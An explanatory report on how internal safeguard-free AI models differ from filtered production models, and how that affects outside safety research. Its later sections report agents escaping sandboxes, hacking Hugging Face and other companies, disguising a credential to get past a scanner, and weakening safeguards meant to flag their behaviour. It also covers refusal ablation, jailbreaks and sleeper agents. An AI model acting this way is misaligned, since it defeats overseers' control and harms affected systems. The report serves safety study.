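# Safeguard-free models inside AI companies and filtered models outside: what the difference means for safety research

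## What separates a company's own model from the product outsiders use

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build large language models, programs that produce text and computer code one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and sell access to them. The model runs on the company's computers, and customers never receive a copy. They send requests and receive replies through an app or through an API, an interface for customers' own programs. In this report, "safeguards" means anything the company adds to stop misuse: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or passing a request to a weaker model. The production model is the version sold to the public, with every safeguard on.

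Insiders (employees of the company that built the model) can use versions without some of these safeguards, and can use them before release. Outsiders (safety researchers, evaluators and academics who work elsewhere) mostly get the production model. This difference hardly matters for many kinds of research, but it does for AI safety research, which often consists of asking a model to do something harmful, or building a situation in which it might, and recording what happens.

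The gap can exist even where both sides have the same model. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations that want Mythos have to apply through a verification programme.

### The path of one request

Suppose an academic asks Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a test of whether an AI agent will steal a password when its task gives it an incentive to. Seven layers can change the response the academic gets.

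The terms of use are the first layer. They determine what the later layers screen for, but filter nothing themselves. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, describes a usage policy that shapes both the model's training and its filters. Anthropic's commercial terms also restrict work on competing AI models. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a filter enforces this restriction and sometimes blocks harmless machine-learning work.

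Outside users also face safeguards that depend on their account. OpenAI can monitor an account more closely, apply stricter blocks, suspend it or ban it if its traffic passes certain risk thresholds, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* similarly describes more sensitive filters for people who repeatedly break the rules. Two people who send the same prompt can therefore get different answers. A researcher who tries two hundred variations on a harmful prompt produces much the same traffic as an attacker, and OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is coarse and may catch some valuable defensive work.

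An input classifier, a separate and smaller model that flags forbidden content, then reads the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company's classifiers run on every request to Fable and check everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results. If the academic's folder contains an article about malware, that article could trigger a block even when the typed question would not. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first decides whether the conversation touches biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the content falls in a forbidden class.

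Anthropic can also let a request through but add text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's words. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its claude.ai app's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. So the same model may behave differently in the app than through the API, where customers write their own system prompts.

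The request then reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for responding safely to the most severe prompts and 0.978 for not refusing harmless ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly better on harmless prompts, scoring 0.989.

An output classifier checks the reply as the model produces it. One of OpenAI's classifiers monitors Astra's activations, the numbers computed inside a model while it processes text. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply and runs a second check on the content, after which the reply either resumes or stops for good. Another monitor checks Astra's chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before its answer) and actions for signs that the agent is acting outside its user's instructions. It can end the conversation,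 and a conversation ended this way through the API cannot resume. An academic who is trying to provoke that behaviour could therefore lose the run.

When a classifier flags a request, the company can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, which is called fallback. Anthropic's apps use fallback by default. Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity, Opus 5 answers those about biology, and a label names the model that replied. Anthropic chose Opus 5 because it cannot give a malicious user as much help, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. API customers have to set up fallback themselves. Without it, a request blocked at the start returns an empty reply with a refusal code and, usually, a category. Anthropic charges for some of these empty replies to discourage people from probing the filters at scale, but only in categories where it measures few false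 positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake).

The last layer is the interface. Even when a reply passes every filter, the customer receives mostly text. Anthropic returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, and asking the model to write out its reasoning in full can trigger a refusal. OpenAI's red-teamers, the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, could read Astra's full chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which the company doesn't show customers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls the customer's position black-box access, which means sending queries and getting outputs back. Grey-box access adds some internal data, and white-box access adds all of it and the ability to retrain the model.

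Most customers rarely notice any of this. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That average covers every kind of use, and the safeguards will probably trigger much more often for a researcher who studies cyberattacks or misbehaving agents.

### Trained in, or wrapped around

Of the seven layers, only refusal training is in the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so everyone who uses those weights gets it. The other six are rules and software around the model, and the company can change them for one customer or field of work. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it planned to give a small number of biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on, CMOtech UK reported.

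OpenAI has made this distinction somewhat less clear. It trained Astra with a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which it can turn on for accounts it considers risky. With that boundary on, the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity help (useful to both defenders and attackers) that it normally gives, so part of the trained behaviour varies by account as well. However, the switch only makes refusals stricter. A company that wants to remove the ordinary refusals will in practice have to serve a different set of weights.

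Both wrapped and trained layers affect measured results. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 give the cleanest comparison for the wrapped kind, since their weights are identical. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's reading of Anthropic's published scores, reports a 5.1-point difference between them on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributed the difference to the cybersecurity safeguards, though according to paddo the affected tasks did not involve cybersecurity. For the trained kind, OpenAI gave Astra 156 questions about errors in laboratory protocols. It scored 48.44% before an adjustment for refusals and 63.46% after, so an outsider who saw only the first score would underestimate the model by about 15 points.

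### Helpful-only and safeguard-free models

A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. "Safeguard-free" here means that refusal training and filters are both absent or greatly reduced. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use the word "railfree", which OpenAI sometimes treats as a synonym for helpful-only. The difference between helpful-only and safeguard-free matters because a company can remove refusal training and keep the filters, or the reverse.

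Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Mythos 5 does not include the classifiers that Fable 5 has. Mythos 5 still has its refusal training, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. An outsider with access to Mythos therefore gets a model that refuses some requests. The opposite arrangement is a helpful-only model behind the usual filters. That model would answer, and a classifier would block the answer before it reached the user.

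To measure the most a model can do, evaluators need both kinds of safeguard removed. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before release with the production classifiers off. OpenAI supplied an ordinary pre-release version and one that was helpful-only for biology. Anthropic has used a helpful-only version of Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign on its own. The fully trained version refused the tasks, so its results would not have shown what the model could do.

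A helpful-only version has its own weights, so its abilities can also differ slightly from those of the model on sale. On one OpenAI test of protein function, the helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary one scored 0.40. On a test of how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored higher, 0.45 to 0.42. Differences this small may be noise, but they are a reason not to assume that the version without refusals always scores higher.

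### Five sources of the gap

Safeguards are one of several reasons why insiders have better models and tools than outsiders do. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, calls the whole difference the model access gap and lists five sources, in declining order of how serious its author expects them to be:

1. Non-release: the company never sells its best internal model, or gives it only to a few partners.
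2. Release delay: outsiders get the model eventually, but insiders have it first. A fixed delay costs more the faster AI progresses.
3. Safeguards: outsiders get the model with refusals and filters that do not bind insiders.
4. Cost and rate limits: the model is on sale, but outsiders cannot afford, or may not send, as many requests as insiders do.
5. Elicitation: insiders can fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a particular task) or draw out its abilities in other ways closed to outsiders.

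The essay's author doubted that safeguards would contribute much to the gap between internal and public models, because no outside safety researcher seemed to be complaining about refusals, companies might come to restrict their own staff too, and identity checks could let legitimate researchers through. Researchers quickly contradicted the first point in the replies. One wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge issue, even on Opus 4.8, for work on AI control, which develops ways to keep an untrustworthy AI system from doing damage. Another, who does strategy research at Forethought, reported being blocked fairly often in the first five or so days of using Fable, on work that consisted of reviewing documents and thinking problems through. These anecdotes don't show how common refusals are, but they come from the people whose access the essay is about. One commenter knew of identity-check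 programmes for cybersecurity but of none that eased the limits on AI research.

Another reason this report focuses mainly on safeguards is that a company can change whose requests go through which filters without selling anything new. When safeguards cause the gap, the company has already released the model and the outsider can pay for it, so only the company's decision about filtering remains.

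### Studying a model and using it

Researchers may want access to a model to study it, as METR does when it measures what a new system can do, or to use it as labour, to write code, run experiments and check arguments in research about something else. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* drew this distinction and thought the two uses were about equally important. The essay is mostly about using models as labour.

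Researchers who use a model for labour need the strongest one, in quantity, with few interruptions. A fallback to Opus is a nuisance but often tolerable, since Opus can usually do the job, if less well. Researchers studying Fable cannot use the fallback's answers, because they come from a different model and are not data about Fable. The evaluation software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore has a setting for specifying Fable 5's fallback model, and it records a refusal if no fallback succeeds. After a fallback, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour if they have fallback enabled. Those replies lack the marker that shows a handover, so evaluators have to check the model name given in each one.

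Studying a model also requires kinds of access that people who use it for work mostly don't need. The same commenter listed fine-tuning, access to the model's internals, and prefilling, which means writing the opening of the model's reply and letting it continue. Turning off every classifier would provide none of these. Full access to an old model's internals helps a researcher study that model but gives them little help with other work.

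### Why companies restrict access

Companies most often cite misuse as their reason for keeping safeguard-free models internal. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack on it in 29 hours, then took 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator with a helpful-only version could get the same help. An evaluator who can examine the classifiers also learns how to get round them, and that knowledge would be valuable to others if it leaked.

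Deeper access creates more opportunities to steal a model's weights. Competitors can also learn from what the interface returns, without stealing anything. Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens, can reveal its size and parts of its design. A competitor can also train its own model on another's outputs, which is called distillation, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking attempts to extract Fable's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues think companies could contain most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of everything an evaluator does. They accept that these measures take staff time, which a company may not have to spare.

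Legal exposure became a practical concern in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Fable 5 soon after its launch because of a jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets past safeguards. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned around the start of July with a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had already set the filters broadly so that it could release the model quickly, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. The export controls gave it another reason to err toward blocking too much.

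## What company staff use: safeguard-free models and internal research agents

AI companies keep safeguard-free models away from customers but regularly produce them, partly as a stage of development. A model still in development may not have finished its safety and alignment training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Staff who work on it may therefore be using a model that lacks the finished version's refusals, whether or not their work requires that.

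### Helpful-only snapshots

Anthropic also deliberately makes models without refusals. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers tests on several helpful-only snapshots, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. Testing several snapshots is a more reliable way to find the most a model can do than testing one, because abilities can rise or fall as training continues and the last snapshot isn't necessarily the most capable. Anthropic was still testing helpful-only versions as of Opus 5.

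An outsider could not repeat this work even with a helpful-only copy of the finished model, because the earlier snapshots are never sold. But the system cards describe formal testing, most of it done to decide whether a model is safe to release, so they don't show that every Anthropic researcher who wants a helpful-only model for an experiment can get one.

### OpenAI's research agents

A research agent is a model that carries out research tasks over many steps, running code and using tools. The main one at OpenAI is Codex, which the company also sells. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, all of whom work for OpenAI or have a paid contract with it, compared how the company's staff and customers use Codex. Nearly everyone inside the company uses it, while adoption outside is lower and more uneven. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output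 tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

The tool itself is not secret. OpenAI staff differ from outside users in how much they use it and in which model they can run it on, which may be one that OpenAI has not released.

OpenAI has published two reports on this work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) brings the figures up to October.

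The success rates come from tasks that researchers gave their agents during ordinary work, not from a fixed test. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for November but kept the bands of estimated human time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A task counts towards the November percentages only if the agent finished it without human intervention.

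| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily use by the median researcher, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

The success rates at least doubled in seven months, but better models may not explain all of the increase. Researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of them, and OpenAI cautioned that its figures don't separate this from a change in ability. OpenAI also left out uncertain outcomes for September, which probably removed much of the open-ended work, where it is hard to tell whether the agent succeeded.

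Success rates also varied widely around that average. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Neither kind of task is typical safety research, so it's hard to know where in that range an experiment on, say, deceptive agents would fall.

People still steer the agents a lot. In the six months before the September report, someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that humans came up with the sampled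 ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The agents are still useful. Attendance at several OpenAI teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months.

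The amount of use may be the hardest part for an outsider to match. In October, each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 a day at list prices, so matching that for twenty working days would cost an academic about $48,000. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. OpenAI noted that spending can rise because staff switch to more expensive models or because a model's behaviour changes, so the dollar figures don't measure how much research gets done.

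By Anthropic's own assessment, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself produced some of the ratings used to calculate these figures. The 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate rather than a share of all the work.

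### Google DeepMind's two accounts

This activity does not necessarily make AI progress faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

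Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account a few weeks later, in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He did not claim that the process runs on its own, as Faisal noted in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026).

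The two accounts partly cover different periods. Google released Argon on 13 October and three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November, so agents may have contributed more to the later ones. The October finding is also based on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave a judgement in an interview, and an assistant can matter a lot in day-to-day work without changing the trend. For the period up to Argon, the October measurement is the better guide. It suggests that an outsider without Google DeepMind's agents lacked some convenience and labour, but perhaps not yet a many-fold increase in research speed.

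OpenAI had made a similar point in September. As agents take over the tasks that are easy to automate, researchers spend more of their time on the remaining ones, which hold back the rest of the work. The company expected overall progress to be slower than one might infer from its counts of code and experiments.

### Do companies run models with the safeguards off?

The most powerful models often run inside AI companies with key safeguards switched off, according to Alan Chan and Sam Manning, policy researchers at the think tank GovAI quoted in the *Fortune* article *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). They had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, among others, on what might happen if automated AI research sets off an intelligence explosion.

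Gioino is clear that the paper is about a future risk, so it is not the evidence for the claim. Chan and Manning made their remarks about present practice at a press briefing in Washington on 29 September, the day after the paper came out. Senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the paper, but that does not mean they endorsed what its lead author told reporters. Chan called missing cybersecurity safeguards only "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents and did not point to a specific incident.

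The companies' own statements confirm part of what he said. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their abilities fully. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, and Anthropic acknowledged that they had been running without the classifiers and safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

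These cases show that both companies turn safeguards off for cybersecurity tests, but not how often staff work without them the rest of the time. The only support for "often" in the *Fortune* article is Chan and Manning's assertion. There is a good reason to remove the filters for these tests, because a classifier that blocks hacking would interfere with a test of hacking. Running the tests without monitoring is much harder to defend, because a monitor that watches the agent and alerts a human when it leaves the test environment would not have lowered any score. OpenAI did have monitoring during the Hugging Face incident, but it failed to flag what the agents were doing.

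### Limits on insiders

*Model access for third-parties*, the essay that set out the five sources of the gap, suggested that companies might eventually restrict their own staff too. Companies did so in 2026, mostly because of what their agents had done.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had given some staff limited access to it. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only to Slack, while the benchmark's own instructions asked for a submission to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent about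 an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the submission.

In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never read the whole credential. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

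OpenAI paused internal access after incidents like these. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Staff got limited access back several weeks before the July post, so the pause must have begun earlier in the summer or in late spring.

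The new internal monitor is easier to work with than the one on the public Astra, which can permanently end an API conversation. When the internal monitor pauses a session, the employee can review what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false.

A much larger interruption began on 20 July, when OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that provides isolated environments for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI gave priority to safety work, and between 20 July and 6 August most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments with Astra went to testing the new safety and security measures.

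On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to higher-security environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cybersecurity abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in these experiments fell by a further 59.2%. Staff had lost some access to Astra, but a 17.2% rise in the computing power allocated to research on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

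OpenAI has since made some of these limits permanent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that training now takes place offline and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

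Such controls are useful only to the extent that the agents cannot weaken them. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make models more capable. The announced rule does not cover safety research, so safety staff could presumably use a new model during those two weeks. This would give them a short lead over their colleagues but would not shorten the wait for outsiders.

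Most of these limits serve a different purpose from the public product's filters. OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors are meant to catch a model that acts against its instructions, while customer filters are mainly meant to detect users who ask for something harmful. An insider can therefore face strict controls and still get an answer to a malware question that the customer filters would block.

### What is not public about safety teams

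The published figures cover research staff in general, so it's hard to tell from them what a safety researcher uses. In its September report, OpenAI counted any member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The $2,400 a day in the November figures may be well above or below what someone studying misaligned agents uses.

At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved from other work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. The count roughly measures where people directed their effort, but it doesn't cover which models they used or whether they had to compete with other teams for computing power.

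The companies' documents also explain little about the practical rules for helpful-only models. An outsider can't tell from them who may run one, who has to approve it, how long approval takes, or whether a safety team can use one for open-ended research as well as for the tests in a system card. It's also unclear how many of the customer filters apply to a safety team's everyday requests. Some insiders may have to ask for an exemption much as an outsider would, though they would ask a colleague and wait less time.

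## Which safety research needs a model without safeguards

Outsiders cannot remove the refusals from Claude or GPT-6 Astra because they don't have the weights. They can remove them from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. Testing one of these models before and after removing its refusals is the most direct way to measure how much refusals alone affect a result.

### FAR.AI's safety-gap experiments

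Four researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, made this comparison with Meta's Llama-3 models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). They tested five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (individual weights). They removed the refusals either by fine-tuning or by refusal ablation, which needs no further training. They did not manage to make a good ablated version of the largest model.

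They measured accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The questions are mostly harmless. To measure compliance, they asked each model 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons, and an automated grader judged whether it had answered or refused. They also had another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rate the answers to 100 trivia questions to check whether removing the refusals had damaged the model in general.

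Each cell below gives the score of the original model, then the fine-tuned version, then the ablated version, in per cent.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57 / 57 / 56 | 2 / 58 / 67 | 80 / 58 / 81 |
| 3 billion | 66 / 67 / 66 | 3 / 70 / 85 | 89 / 74 / 87 |
| 8 billion | 73 / 73 / 74 | 0 / 73 / 98 | 93 / 70 / 92 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82 / 82 / 82 | 18 / 78 / 99 | 97 / 84 / 98 |
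| 405 billion | 85 / 85 / – | 3 / 80 / – | 97 / 92 / – |

Accuracy hardly changed at any model size, so the refusals had affected what the models were willing to write but not their knowledge. Fine-tuning lowered trivia scores by 23 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 5 points for the largest, while ablation barely changed them. An evaluator who removes refusals by fine-tuning may therefore still underestimate the model's capabilities somewhat.

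The researchers estimate "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying accuracy by compliance. The safety gap is how much this product rises when the refusals are removed. For the 405-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning raises it from about 0.03 (0.85 × 0.03) to 0.68 (0.85 × 0.80), a gap of 0.65. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the gap is 0.32.

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size. It is wider for the largest model than for the smallest, but it doesn't widen at every step. After fine-tuning, the gap falls from 0.53 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.49 for the 70-billion-parameter model, because the original version of the larger model already answered 18% of the dangerous questions.

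Someone who could test only the original models would also have ranked them wrongly. The 70-billion-parameter model would have looked several times as dangerous as the 405-billion-parameter one, with a product of 0.15 compared with 0.03. After fine-tuning removes the refusals, the larger model scores slightly higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.64.

The size of the effect depends on how firmly the developer trained the model to refuse. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models complied with 74% of the biology questions before ablation, so its refusals concealed much less of what it could do. The 72-billion-parameter version's compliance rose from 21% to 98% after ablation.

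The product is a proxy that relies on the model being as accurate on dangerous biology questions as on harmless ones. If it isn't, the product may overstate the danger. An open-weight model wrote the dangerous questions, and the grader checked for compliance without comparing the answers with an expert's. The tested models also had no classifiers around them, so the experiments cover only safeguards trained into the model.

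### Why a refusal hides capability

On an ordinary open-ended test, a model's score is the share of questions it answers multiplied by the share of those answers that are right. A model that answers nothing therefore scores zero, however capable it is. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama answered almost none of the biological weapons questions, yet it got 73% of the multiple-choice questions right.

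The FAR.AI team could see this because of how they scored the multiple-choice test. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D as its first token and took the highest as its answer, even when its most likely reply was a refusal. This method works on a fully safeguarded model, but it requires token probabilities and measures only knowledge. It doesn't test whether the model would help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment over forty messages, which may matter more for real misuse.

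The wording of a refusal also isn't enough to tell whether a model can't or won't comply. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) scores "cannot" and "will not" separately because a single reply may contain both. If a model says it has no tool for running a command and then describes how to run it, the study counts this as a capability limit, not a refusal.

Refusals can also spread to harmless questions about a harmful subject. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers pruned models by deleting some of their weights to see which abilities would disappear. Some pruned models then refused nearly all requests involving harmful content, even requests to recognise it or explain why it was harmful. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had lost those abilities or were blocked from showing them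 by a "refusal gate", so they prefilled the start of the reply to get past it. Many outsiders who study commercial models cannot prefill replies.

Filters on the newest public models have made even harmless science tests hard to interpret. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The testing company Vals AI ran the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th.

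Neither figure measures Fable 5's own ability. The higher one includes another model's answers, and the lower one counts every blocked question as wrong. Scoring only the questions Fable 5 answered wouldn't fix this, because the filters block mostly biology and chemistry questions, and the remaining questions may be easier or harder than those.

### Which version each kind of research needs

Not all safety research has this problem. The table sorts the main kinds by the version they need.

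| Research | Version needed | What happens with the wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | Safeguard-free | Refusals count as failures and the score comes out too low |
| Testing safeguards | Production | The researcher tests protections that users don't have |
| Building deliberately misaligned models for study | Any the researcher can fine-tune | The researcher can only prompt the model to act a part |
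| Generating harmful examples to train detectors | Any that will write them | The examples are few or too mild |
| Evaluating alignment | The version the company will deploy | The findings may not carry over |
| Theory, forecasting and most coding | Any strong model that is not interrupted | The work takes longer, but the result is usually sound |

The entry for dangerous capabilities is the least disputed, and it is why METR sought a safeguard-free version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiple-choice tests can put a lower bound on what a production model knows, as long as the filters let the questions through. Since Fable 5, evaluators can no longer assume that biology questions will get through.

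To test safeguards, by contrast, researchers seem to need the public product, because that is what they want to attack. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models as deployed, on chemistry and biology. It scored their hazardous knowledge, their resistance to a persistent attacker, and how usable the harmful content was when they complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and those that resisted well did not write less usable content when they did comply. An AI judge scored resistance and harm. It ranked the results in broadly the same order as three human experts did, but scored them higher, by about 24 points out of 100 for resistance and 18 for harm, so the team uses the scores only to rank models.

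Some of that resistance came from outside the models. The services sometimes dropped requests without replying, at rates of up to 78.6%. A test on bare weights would have missed this protection, but testing only the production model doesn't show what would have happened if the filter had failed. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given government testers in Britain and the US several versions of their classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores and known weaknesses. An outsider with only the public product can discover that a safeguard fails, but often can't tell which part failed or why.

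A high refusal rate also doesn't mean that a safeguard is good. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) covers eight models from US companies, each of which attempted 20 hacking challenges five times. GPT-5.2 refused most often, 62% of the time. The researchers wanted models to notice that their target was a live production system and refuse for that reason, but this happened in only 18 of the 800 runs. Researchers can study this only in models that have their trained refusals.

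Researchers who build misaligned models need to change the weights, so a commercial model without filters is useful to them only if the company also allows fine-tuning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models whose deceptive behavior persisted through safety training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model broadly misaligned.

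Open-weight models are enough for much of this work, though findings from them may not hold for stronger closed models. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 405-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 examples with only safe responses, its compliance with the biological weapons questions rose from 3% to 77%. A researcher who trains a flaw into a model therefore needs a comparison model with similar but harmless training. Without one, the researcher may mistake lost refusals for the flaw.

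Whether researchers need a special model to write harmful examples depends on the examples they want. For its compliance tests, the FAR.AI team used an open-weight DeepSeek model to write questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and kept the 1,111 that the filter model Llama Guard did not class as safe. In an earlier project, the team used GPT-4o, an ordinary commercial model at the time, to turn about 400 harmless chemistry questions into dangerous-sounding ones, but Llama Guard rated only 39 of the rewritten questions unsafe.

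Neither set includes answers. A detector that reads a model's output needs examples of harmful answers to learn from, and a production model is much less likely to write those than a model without safeguards. An open-weight model might be good enough, but its answers may be too crude to train a detector that has to recognise a frontier model's more expert output.

Alignment evaluators have to decide which version of a model counts as the deployed one, and the best choice is probably the deployed weights with the filters off. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found low rates of it. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo was concerned the model might have recognised the tests and adjusted its behaviour. Testing a helpful-only version would not have resolved that concern, because its training differs and its behaviour may too.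 With the complete public product, however, a filter may end the run, or another model may take over, just when the behaviour becomes interesting.

Safeguards can also affect what an evaluator can conclude about alignment. Anthropic removed a footnote about alignment properties from the system card covering Fable 5 because the footnote no longer applied after the company replaced one of the model's safeguards. If staff use a version with fewer safeguards inside the company, that is also a deployment, and the version needs its own evaluation.

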